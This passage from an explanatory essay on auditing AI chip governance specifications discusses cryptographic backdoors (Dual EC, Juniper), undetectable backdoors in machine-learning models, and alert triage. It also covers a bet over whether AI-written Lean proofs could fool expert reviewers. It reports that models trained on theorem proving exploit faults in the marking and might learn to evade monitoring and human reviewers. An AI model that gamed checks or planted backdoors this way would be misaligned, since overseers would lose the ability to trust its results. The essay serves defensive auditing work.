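An authority can close this gap by building each checker from the logged source, with no separate release file. Auditors should treat test data and build scripts as part of that source. They could also delete the test data before they rebuild, since a checker shouldn't need it to compile.

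AI models can also compare binaries when nobody can reproduce them. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 read summaries of the differences between compiled versions of xz and marked the harmful version as malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, missed it when working from its own summaries. The xz attack was already famous by then, so this is weak evidence that a model would recognise a new attack.

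### What a chip can prove about itself

The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for a proof's guarantee to hold. Rebuilding the checker and testing the compiler cover much of the software. The auditor still needs to know that a particular chip runs the binary in the log.

Attestation is meant to confirm that the running checker is the one that was reviewed. When the chip starts, it hashes the checker it is about to load, signs the hash with a private key stored inside the chip, and sends the result to the auditor. If the hash matches the log entry and the auditor has rebuilt that entry from the reviewed source code, the signed hash links the chip to that code. This holds only if the key is still secret and the code that computes the hash is trustworthy. A hash taken at startup also can't show whether something later altered the checker in memory.

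A chip can check the log itself before it runs anything. Google's *Firmware Transparency* demonstrates this on a simulated device. The device won't start if an attacker replaces its firmware, even if the attacker has stolen the signing key, because the new firmware isn't in the log. The attacker then adds the firmware to the log, where a monitor finds it. The ArmoredWitness works similarly. Its bootloader, the first replaceable program to run, checks the operating system against the log, and the operating system checks the main application.

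These checks depend on the first program in the chain. The developers of the ArmoredWitness acknowledge that they could have secretly installed firmware that skips the checks, and such a device could also misreport what it runs. They therefore provide a tool that doesn't rely on the device's own report. ArmoredWitness' *Device Firmware Verification Tool* (2025) explains that the tool puts the device into recovery mode and copies out the installed firmware, so that the owner can compare it with the log. This would be harder with the AI chips that Petrie and colleagues propose, because the tamper-proof enclosure that keeps attackers out would also obstruct inspectors. The designers would have to include a way for inspectors to read the stored firmware without being able to change it.

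Copying out the firmware doesn't reveal altered circuits. Thompson warned that harmful changes become harder to detect at lower levels. He thought a well-hidden one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". Wheeler thinks double-compiling could in principle extend to chips, but there is no simple way to tell whether two chips are identical. Inspectors would need tools such as electron microscopes, and harmless manufacturing defects would show up as differences. Chip designers often don't know exactly what the factory makes, because manufacturers modify designs and keep the details confidential.

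A result for one chip also applies only to that chip. If 1 per cent of an authority's chips had altered circuits, and inspectors could always recognise the alteration, they would still miss it 37 per cent of the time with a random sample of 100 chips, and about 5 per cent of the time with a sample of 300.

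## Unexplained constants and learned components

Even an unaltered chip with a sound checker applies whatever values the specification contains, and some of those values mean nothing to a human reader. Suppose the authority extends the exemption for factory self-tests to a list of maintenance programs:

```
permit(j) = (licensed(j) and ops(j) ≤ 10^25 and age(j) ≤ 30)
            or hash(program(j)) in EXEMPT
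```

The log entry prints all 400 hashes in EXEMPT, each 64 characters long. 399 belong to maintenance programs, and one belongs to a program that trains models of any size. The specification is completely public, and a solver would correctly report that it newly permits 400 programs, but nobody can tell from a hash what a program does. Public keys are just as opaque, since a key doesn't reveal who holds its private half. If part of the specification is a neural network, the entry may also contain billions of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the network behaves.

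The authority can clear up doubts about a hash by publishing the program. Some constants are harder to investigate because they may hide a secret even when everyone knows exactly how a program uses them.

### The two constants in Dual EC

Computers make encryption keys with random number generators, which stretch a short secret value into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns a generator's internal state can calculate the rest of the stream and any keys made from it. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised a generator called Dual EC DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed.

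Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point Q to itself *d* times gives the point *d*Q. A computer can do this quickly even when *d* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from Q and *d*Q to *d*. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From its secret state *s*, the generator calculates

```
output      =  first coordinate of sQ
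next state  =  first coordinate of sP
```

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. They can recover the point *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *d*:

```
d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP
```

This gives them the next state, from which they can compute every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

Anyone can easily produce such a pair of points by choosing Q and *d* first and then calculating P. But some *d* exists for every pair, even one picked at random, so no test of P and Q can show whether anyone knows *d*. Only the history of how the points were chosen could show that, and NIST published no account of it.

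In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem in a short conference talk. They had made their own pair of constants with a known *d* and could recover the generator's state from 32 bytes of output. They said the designer could have known *d*, but did not accuse anyone of planting a back door. They also suggested ways to remove the risk.

NIST kept the standard for more than six and a half years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. In September 2013, newspapers reported on NSA documents Edward Snowden had leaked. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), these reports indicated that the generator was part of a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. NIST then advised against using the generator, and withdrew it from its recommendations in April 2014. Shumow and Ferguson had found everything the public text could reveal, but no rule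 required NIST to explain or replace the constants.

NIST had also changed the algorithm in a way that few people noticed. In the June 2006 version, the back door was difficult to exploit if a program mixed additional input into the generator. In March 2007, NIST added a step that is important for the back door to work. The web page *Dual EC DRBG* recounts that two researchers, Green and Checkoway, had recognised that this step was important without realising that it had been added later. Tanja Lange noticed the change in January 2014. An auditor who compared each version with its predecessor would have seen the new step in 2007, though perhaps not its purpose.

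Replacing a constant can also give somebody else a back door. Juniper Networks used Dual EC in the operating system of its firewalls, with its own Q instead of NIST's. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system. Researchers who compared versions of the software found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Juniper had said that a second generator processed the output of Dual EC, but a bug skipped that step and exposed the raw output. Anyone who knew *d* for the new Q could therefore decrypt private traffic that passed through the firewalls.

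The attackers only needed to change 32 bytes to do this and could leave the algorithm alone. Comparing the two versions reveals the new constant, but the old one looks equally random. Juniper had not shown how it chose its own Q, so outsiders could not be sure the original was safe either.

### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

Another set of constants from the NSA looked suspicious for decades and turned out to be ordinary. In 2000 NIST published several standard elliptic curves, including P-256, which helps to secure much of the web. Each curve has an equation of the form

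```
y² = x³ + ax + b
```

The designers hashed a 20-byte value called a seed to get *b*, so they could not choose *b* directly. But they could have tried one seed after another until they got a curve with a weakness known only to them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification".

Cook (2026) observes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the Dual EC back door gave people a reason to be suspicious of the NSA's other numbers. The seeds for NIST's elliptic curves are not the constants in Dual EC, as Schneier (2023) pointed out in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Most specialists trusted the curves despite the suspicion. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that a weakness known to the NSA was unlikely to have escaped everyone else for so long.

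The agency couldn't settle the question because the people who made the seeds had forgotten how. One of them, Jerry Solinas, recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and amateur investigators searched for the phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had instead traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

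Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* with a separate program that reproduces the seeds. The program starts drand48 with a time in seconds, takes 20 bytes as a seed, and moves on to the next 20 if the resulting curve is unsuitable. The seed of P-256 is the 1,842nd that the program produces when the starting time is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

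The explanation still has a gap. About half the seeds that passed the known tests never became published curves, and nobody knows why. One of them comes before the seed of P-256. Valsorda suspects an irregularity in the original software, such as a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time, and calculates how much the gap could matter. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it:

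```
63 million seconds × 16 seeds ≈ 10^9 choices ≈ 2^30
```

The attack people had feared would have needed about 2^70 choices, a trillion times as many. An auditor can therefore rule out a particular kind of manipulation without knowing every detail of how somebody chose a constant, if the known details leave few enough alternatives.

Dual EC and the curves both came from the NSA and contained numbers that nobody could explain, so an auditor who judged by appearances would have treated them alike. An unexplained constant is grounds for inquiry but not evidence of harm. Even when a constant is harmless, missing records leave doubt about it. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust" in the systems that protect the internet. An authority should log each constant's origin on the day it chooses the constant, since even the people who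 chose it may later remember the origin wrongly.

### Constants that anyone can recalculate

A better remedy is to derive constants by a published procedure that anyone can rerun. For Dual EC, NIST could have hashed a public sentence to get Q. The designer could have tried a billion sentences and still not known *d* for any of the resulting points.

This protection is weaker for curves, because each curve a dishonest designer generates is another chance to find a weak one. Starting from a famous number doesn't fully solve the problem. The Brainpool curves of 2005 take their seeds from π and *e*, but a designer could just as plausibly have used the square root of 2. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how the difficulty of sabotaging a standard depends on what the public will accept. Suppose people would accept any of 20 famous numbers, 10 hash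 functions, 10 ways of encoding the input and 50 starting positions. That gives 100,000 innocent-looking procedures. If one curve in 100,000 had a secret weakness, an attacker who tried all the procedures would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a weak curve.

To prevent this, the authority can fix the procedure before anyone knows the result. It first logs the exact program that will calculate the constant. Each signing state then picks a secret random number and logs a hash of it. Once all the hashes are in the log, the states reveal their numbers, and the program hashes them together to produce the constant. As long as one state picked its number at random and kept it secret until then, the others can't steer the result. The last state to reveal its number could work out the result first and refuse to reveal if it dislikes the outcome, which would force a new attempt. The log would record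 the refusal, and each refusal would give that state only one more try.

Not every value can come from such a procedure. If the authority derived a licensing office's key pair from public text, anyone could calculate the private key and issue licences. A threshold should instead follow from an argument about risk, and a round number at least leaves little room for manipulation. A limit of 1.0372 × 10^25 operations might come from a careful calculation, or someone might have set it so that one company's next training run falls just below it.

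| Value | What the value doesn't reveal | What to log with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Why the authority chose this number | The calculation and its data |
| Random-looking constant | Whether anyone knows a secret about it | The procedure, before the result exists |
| Public key | Who can use the private key | The holder's signed statement and a witnessed record of how they made the key |
| Hash of a program | What the program does | The program and its source code |
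| Neural-network weights | How the network responds to untested inputs | The training program, data and random numbers |

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Weights pose the hardest problem in this table. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key. Anyone with this key can get an application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last few digits of the amount.

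Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove that undetectable backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, which depend on how much the auditor can see:

| What the auditor can examine | Models | Assumption |
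|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse |
| Every weight and all the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, from either of two training methods | For one method, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard; for the other, it is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data |

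No one has proved any of these assumptions, but much of modern cryptography would fail without one-way functions, and newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the lattice problems.

If a backdoor is undetectable, then for any efficient test that an auditor might run,

```
P(an honest model passes) − P(a backdoored model passes) ≈ 0
```

A test that passes 99 per cent of honest models also passes about 99 per cent of backdoored ones, so the auditor can't block the backdoored models without blocking the honest ones too. Certificates of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input can't change the answer, have the same problem. For any training method that produces robust models, an attacker could produce a model that looks the same but in which some small change to each input changes the answer.

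The theorem does not show that any model in use has such a backdoor. Its second version covers only very simple networks, though *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since proved a similar result for some networks with many layers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also narrows the threat by proving that a backdoor planted only through labels can't have the protection of a cryptographic secret. The most studied attacks on language models plant backdoors this way, by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. If a model can learn from training which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender can learn the same thing by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

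The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such inputs hard to obtain. The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training. An authority that trained its own model, or paid a contractor to do so, would have to worry about both kinds of attack.

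### Learned parts of a specification

Suppose the authority decides that only training runs need a licence, and logs a neural network that estimates from a job's code how likely it is to be one:

```
permit(j) = licensed(j) or training_score(j) < 0.01
```

The contractor who trained the network kept a backdoor key. An operator who buys the key can add a few pointless instructions to a huge training run, which lowers the run's score to 0.001, so the chip runs it without a licence. Every proof about the chip can still be valid, because the chip does what the formula requires. Testing the network on thousands of ordinary jobs wouldn't reveal the problem, and a later specification that kept the network could pass a strictness check with the backdoor intact.

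A backdoor in a learned world model could do similar damage. If a network predicts what a robot's actions will lead to, someone with the key could arrange a situation in which it wrongly predicts no harm. A proof that relied on this prediction would show only that the robot is safe in the model. A backdoor in a learned verifier would be worse, because a key holder could get it to approve a program directly.

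By contrast, a backdoor in a network that only searches for proofs does not endanger the guarantee, because a proof checker tests every proof the network finds. Where possible, an authority should use learned components only for tasks whose results something simpler can check. In the example, the chips could count operations instead of using a network to recognise training runs.

If the authority does need a learned part, it can try to control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because their backdoors for simple networks require tampering only with those numbers. The client could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, much as the signing states would generate a constant. But producing the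 proof would take considerably more work than the training. It would also help only if the client already knew how to train the model, and many clients hire a trainer because they don't.

Briefly retraining the finished model may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before but standard further training does not change it.

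### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. One method is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This can neutralise a backdoor that depends on a tiny, exact change to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger change that survives it.

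Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose methods that don't depend on the size of the change. They compare them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of questions. Suppose an attacker has corrupted its answer to 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for the pieces instead:

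```
7 + 30  = 37
5 − 30  = 75    (modulo 100)
37 + 75 = 12    (modulo 100)
```

The user gets the right answer without asking for 7 + 5. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent. If the user repeats the process many times with new random numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a small decision tree. The defender doesn't have to trust the model but needs evidence that it is accurate on average, which random tests can provide. The defender also has to know something about the true answers and how the inputs vary. The basic method for linear formulas also magnifies errors, so with 1,000 input variables, the model's answers on nearly all inputs have to be 20,000 times as accurate as the answer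 the user needs.

It might also be possible to refuse a suspicious input when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse a game in which an attacker changes a function's answer on a randomly chosen input while leaving almost all its other answers unchanged. The defender sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the altered one. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, but that under certain cryptographic assumptions none exists for general circuits of practical size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so these results offer little reassurance about them.

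Removal would work best on simple components of AI safety specifications. If a cluster's power use rises almost in proportion to the number of active chips, an auditor could use the method for linear formulas to clean a network that predicts power use. The authority could also fit a linear formula to public measurements and log the formula instead of the network, so there would be no network weights to distrust. Neither remedy would work on a network that judges whether a piece of advice will harm someone, because harm follows no such formula.

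## Sorting real alarms from false ones, and deciding what to do

Every check in an audit raises alarms, and most are harmless. Auditors who treat every alarm as serious soon run out of time, while those who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. Web certificates are a good example, because their owners have been watching public logs for years.

### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

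Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at that address that millions of devices use to look up websites. It had not authorised any of the certificates. Anyone who had one of the private keys and could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and a monitor that warns customers about this kind of certificate, but it learned about these twelve from outsiders in September 2025.

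Cloudflare admits three failures in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The company had not built good enough filters to pick out suspicious certificates, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand. It also had not switched on alerts for all of its domains because they were too noisy.

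Cloudflare also failed to act on the first warnings from people. Someone posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September. The next day somebody reported them through Cloudflare's private channel for security researchers, and staff misjudged the report. They misjudged a second private report early on 3 September. Later that morning, 30 hours after the first private report, they noticed a message on a public mailing list and replied within 34 minutes. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the following morning.

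Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most software that uses its lookup service doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have issued them without logging them. If chips rejected unlogged approvals, discovery wouldn't depend on that kind of luck, but somebody would still have to read the alerts.

In 2026 Cloudflare reduced the false alarms from its certificate monitor. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, explain that the monitor covers more than 650,000 customer domains and used to send an alert each time Cloudflare renewed a certificate, which could happen six times a year. One customer turned the alerts off and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Cloudflare now records a hash of the public key whenever it orders a certificate for a customer. When a certificate appears in a log, the monitor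 hashes its public key and sends no alert if the hash matches one on record.

This filter is hard to evade because an outsider can't get a certificate for Cloudflare's key without the private half. A filter that ignored certificates with "test" in the name would have been easy to evade and would have hidden most of Fina's certificates. But the new filter would miss a bad certificate that an insider ordered through Cloudflare's own system, since the key would match. An auditor of specifications mainly faces this insider problem, as with amendment B.

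### How many alarms are real

Suppose an authority logs 2,000 approvals a year, because every exempted program and every build of a checker needs its own, and two of them are harmful. An automatic check flags 90 per cent of harmful approvals and 5 per cent of harmless ones. With these invented figures, the flags in a typical year are

```
harmful and flagged:     2 × 0.90      =   1.8
harmless and flagged:    1,998 × 0.05  =  99.9
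all flags:                               101.7

share that is harmful:   1.8 / 101.7   ≈   1.8%
```

The check looks accurate, yet more than 98 per cent of its flags are false alarms, because harmless approvals are so much more common than harmful ones. An auditor who worked through two flags a week would meet a harmful approval about once every seven months. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, since it would raise the share only to 2 per cent. Reducing the false alarms helps much more:

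| | 5% of harmless approvals flagged | 0.5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per year | 101.7 | 11.8 |
| Harmful approvals among them | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share that is harmful | 1.8% | 15% |
| Work at eight hours per flag | 814 hours | 94 hours |

To get this improvement, an auditor could automatically dismiss a flag if a solver proves that the new text refines the old one, provided that definitions and assumptions are unchanged. As with Cloudflare's key, a dishonest author can't fake the proof by choosing the right words. Dismissing every change that the authority describes as routine maintenance would save just as much time but give no protection, because a dishonest authority could describe any change that way.

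A filter can also remove real alarms. If it cut the detection rate from 90 to 45 per cent, the share of flags that marked harmful approvals would still be about 8 per cent, far better than before, but more than half of the harmful approvals would get no review. The auditor should therefore plant known faults in copies of old entries and count how many are still flagged after filtering.

If an authority made only four approvals a year, the auditor could study each one in full and use the automatic checks only to decide where to start.

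### Authors who know the checks

The 90 per cent figure would come from tests on known faults, most of which are mistakes. Suppose one of the two harmful approvals each year is deliberate, and its author always adjusts the text until the public check raises no flag. The check would then miss an expected 1.1 harmful approvals a year instead of 0.2. The filtered check would raise about 11 flags instead of 12, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect anything.

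The authority can also create false alarms deliberately. If it filed 200 harmless approvals worded oddly enough to raise flags, auditors would need another 1,600 hours to examine them. They might respond by making the check less sensitive, and the authority could then file the harmful approval without raising a flag. A sudden rise in the number of flags is therefore worth investigating in its own right.

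Keeping some test cases private makes this kind of tuning harder. Random review also helps, because an author can't lower the chance of being selected by rewriting the text. The better filter in the table saves 720 hours a year, enough for 90 full eight-hour reviews of approvals that raised no flag, or 4.5 per cent of them. The chance of catching any particular approval is low, but auditors can raise it for approvals that could do serious damage by concentrating on those. If only 300 of the 2,000 affect large training runs, 90 reviews would cover 30 per cent of them.

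### A bet on how long a false proof can survive

A full review can also fail if the author is skilled enough. In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to verify software, bet $256 on whether a review by Lean's experts would fail this way. One specializes in security, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms, which change how Lean processes other code.

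The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets three conditions. It must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing it, and at least 48 hours must go by before anyone finds a flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a statement that subtly fails to mean what it seems to mean.

Both bettors expect AI models to find more soundness bugs and to cheat with them, and disagree only about the reviewers. The security specialist argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can mark every answer. Such training has repeatedly produced models that exploit faults in the marking. A model that learned to get past both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring might well have learned to fool human readers too, who are bad at spotting tricks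 in deliberately confusing code.

The metaprogrammer replies that such tricks are brittle. Lean offers many ways to examine a proof, and one that deceives the kernel usually looks wrong when examined another way. For example, Lean's front end would have rejected the definition behind the false Collatz disproof, and inspecting that definition in Lean's interactive viewer also produces an error. Reviewers can automatically convert every definition in a proof to ordinary source code and check whether the front end accepts it. They can also work from an exported file that contains only data, so a malicious proof can't run code on their computers. An author who tampers with how Lean reads source code has to use distinctive commands, which a text search will often find.

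The metaprogrammer also worries about volume. Experts are good at auditing a short file, but a language model can write 100 million lines and hide a small exploit in them. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 200,000 hours to read them all. The metaprogrammer concedes having said little about attacks in which the trusted statement itself is wrong, which are the main concern for an auditor of specifications.

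The security specialist could lose the bet even if false proofs were common, because the bet counts only proofs that attract experts, and those will mostly be proofs of famous conjectures. An operator's proof that an accounting program obeys the chip rule wouldn't attract them. An authority can set a maximum length for specifications and their supporting definitions, so that auditors can read every line before an approval takes effect. It can't limit the length of proofs as tightly, which is one more reason to run several checkers.

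### What Grok's public prompt revealed

Outsiders might do better with a specification in plain language. Since 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has published the system prompt, or standing instructions in ordinary English, that its chatbot Grok follows when answering questions on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to prevent employees from changing them without review (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

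On Sunday 6 July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and another that allowed "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge reported both the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, and warned that xAI might have made other changes that were not public. On Tuesday morning, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed a rightward shift in Grok's answers to the new instructions.

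That same Tuesday, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to the published lines. But in a statement three days later, xAI blamed a different change, which had reached Grok through other code and added old instructions.

| Pacific time, July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 6, 4:01 pm | xAI adds the new lines to the public prompt |
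| Monday 7 | The press reports the new lines |
| Monday 7, about 11 pm | A code update adds old instructions that are not in the public prompt |
| Tuesday 8, 7:53 am | Fortune publishes Hansen's explanation |
| Tuesday 8, morning | xAI notices the bad replies and starts to investigate |
| Tuesday 8, about 3:13 pm | xAI turns Grok off on X |
| Tuesday 8, late | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt |

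xAI says it tested the instructions by removing some of them and observing the effect, and identified three as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for this line in the history of the published prompts and found that it had never been there. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so nothing ensured that it matched what Grok was using.

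Outsiders therefore spotted a suspicious change within a day, but according to xAI, it was the wrong one. xAI's explanation is plausible, since the worst posts appeared while the old instructions were active, and xAI later restored the "politically incorrect" line. However, the explanation relies on the company's own experiments. Neither change easily explains some of Grok's earlier posts. The Verge found that Grok had repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood before the new lines appeared on GitHub, though xAI could have started using those lines before publishing them.

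A reader of the old instructions might not have objected to them. The other two that xAI blamed told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Both sound harmless, but they led Grok to match the tone of extremists. Testing a prompt is a more reliable way to find this kind of fault than reading it, and outsiders can test any prompt they can see. The Decoder describes how the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May prompt, but answered under the July one.

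Auditors who repeat such tests on the live system can also detect unpublished changes. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October 2025, scores on the public website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. xAI published no explanation, but scores through the API averaged about 25 both times, which suggests that the company had changed something only on the website.

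Other companies' documents are not firmly tied to their running systems either. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five of Anthropic's published system prompts with leaked versions, which were five to eight times as long. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 names the model family but not the dated version the company tested. In a log of AI safety specifications, attestation and the refusal of unlogged approvals are meant to close this gap. The auditor should confirm that they do before spending a week on the text.

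Even when the relevant text is public, people may notice it too late. In January 2026, xAI faced criticism because Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children. Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* drew attention to Grok's public safety rules, which xAI had last updated two months earlier. The rules prohibited help with child sexual abuse material if a user clearly intended it, but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users requested images of young women. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told Belanger that someone who wanted to look safe while still permitting a lot would write something close to this policy. The same wording could also have resulted from carelessness.

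### From a flag to a revocation

An auditor who finds a suspicious entry needs stronger evidence for each step that costs other people more.

| Step | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Rank the flag | Any flag |
| Demand the authority's reason | A change that the reason in the log does not explain |
| Reproduce the counterexample | A specific case that the text appears to permit |
| Get a second auditor | A case that the first auditor can reproduce from the logged files |
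| Publish | Agreement between the two auditors, or a missed deadline |
| Suspend the approval | A risk of harm that outweighs the cost of delay |
| Revoke the approval | A confirmed harmful case that the authority can't justify |

A flag is most urgent when the damage could be large, the approval takes effect soon, or the effects would be hard to reverse. Amendment B, which lets a job of 10^27 operations run, should come before a vague definition that affects only small jobs. Changes to the checker or the list of signers also belong near the top, because they affect every later approval. A small exception belongs there too if it completes a dangerous series of exceptions.

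**The authority's reason.** Before asking the authority for its reason, the auditor should publish a hash of the finding, so that nobody can later dispute what the auditor knew or when. The request should set a deadline well before the approval takes effect. The auditor should then check each claim in the answer. Fina, for example, said its staff had typed the wrong address while testing. The evidence partly supports this, since the certificates named a fictional company called TEST D.D. and Fina had revoked five of them within 33 minutes. But Fina had made the same error twelve times in 18 months. It also said it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, so it looked for signs of misuse. A satisfactory reason for a specification would explain every newly permitted case, including any the auditor didn't ask about.

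**Reproduction.** The auditor uses the files in the log to evaluate the old and new rules on the suspicious case, working on a clean computer. For a faulty checker, the auditor runs the smallest known proof of False. For instructions in plain language, the auditor repeats the same questions many times under both versions, because a chatbot's answers vary, and then removes one line at a time to find the cause. If the case doesn't reproduce, the auditor should find out why before closing the flag, because the first result may have depended on a file that the authority never logged.

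A second auditor should use different tools and see the entry before hearing the first auditor's explanation. Deciding whether a newly permitted job is harmful takes judgement, and people who expect to find harm tend to see it, so the first auditor could send the suspicious entry along with several unflagged ones, without saying which is which.

**Publication.** The 1.1.1.1 case is a good argument for publishing early, because two private reports failed and a public one worked within the hour. Faults that an attacker could use immediately are an exception. If chips are already running a faulty checker, the auditor should give the details privately to the authority and the chip makers, and announce a date for publishing them. The auditor should publish on that date whether or not anyone replies.

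**Suspension.** Let *p* be the probability that the approval is harmful, *H* the harm it would do if it stayed in force, and *D* the cost of delaying a harmless approval. If a suspension would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

```
p × H > (1 − p) × D
```

If *H* is ten times *D*, *p* must be above 9 per cent. In the earlier example, a flag from the better check would meet this standard (15 per cent), but one from the original check would not (1.8 per cent). If *H* is a hundred times *D*, the threshold falls to 1 per cent and either flag is enough. When so much is at stake, the suspension should come first and the other steps follow while it is in force.

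Chips can keep running while a rule is suspended by enforcing the old and new rules together until the auditors finish, which also keeps any emergency restriction in place. The authority could let any two of the five signing states order a suspension. This would give them little new power, since an approval needs four signatures and two states can already block it by refusing to sign. The authority would still need to limit how long a suspension lasts and how often the same states can repeat it. A suspended checker is simpler to handle, because chips can go back to requiring the old checker's agreement.

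**Revocation.** Auditors don't have to prove intent to justify revoking an approval, because a loophole is equally dangerous whether or not somebody planned it. A counterexample can't prove intent. Proving it takes evidence from outside the text, such as a draft showing that somebody removed a safeguard after a check had flagged its absence elsewhere, a false statement in the authority's reason, or an operator's use of the loophole before anyone had published it. An honest authority will usually correct the fault quickly and look for similar ones, but a dishonest one may do the same once caught.

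Intent matters more for the follow-up. After an error, the authority should fix the process that let it through, and auditors should search for the same mistake in other entries. After deliberate sabotage, they should re-examine everything the same people drafted or signed, including unflagged entries, and treat those people's keys as unsafe.

An authority can also lose its role after repeated errors. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that in 2016 the security company Symantec and its partners wrongly issued certificates for several domains, including google.com. Symantec revoked them quickly, but there had been so many wrongly issued certificates that Google and other browser makers still stopped trusting Symantec, which they could do without its consent. With AI chips, the signing states themselves would have to approve an update that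 removed one of them. If any four of five can approve it, they can remove one bad signer, but if two are working together, the other three can't remove either of them.
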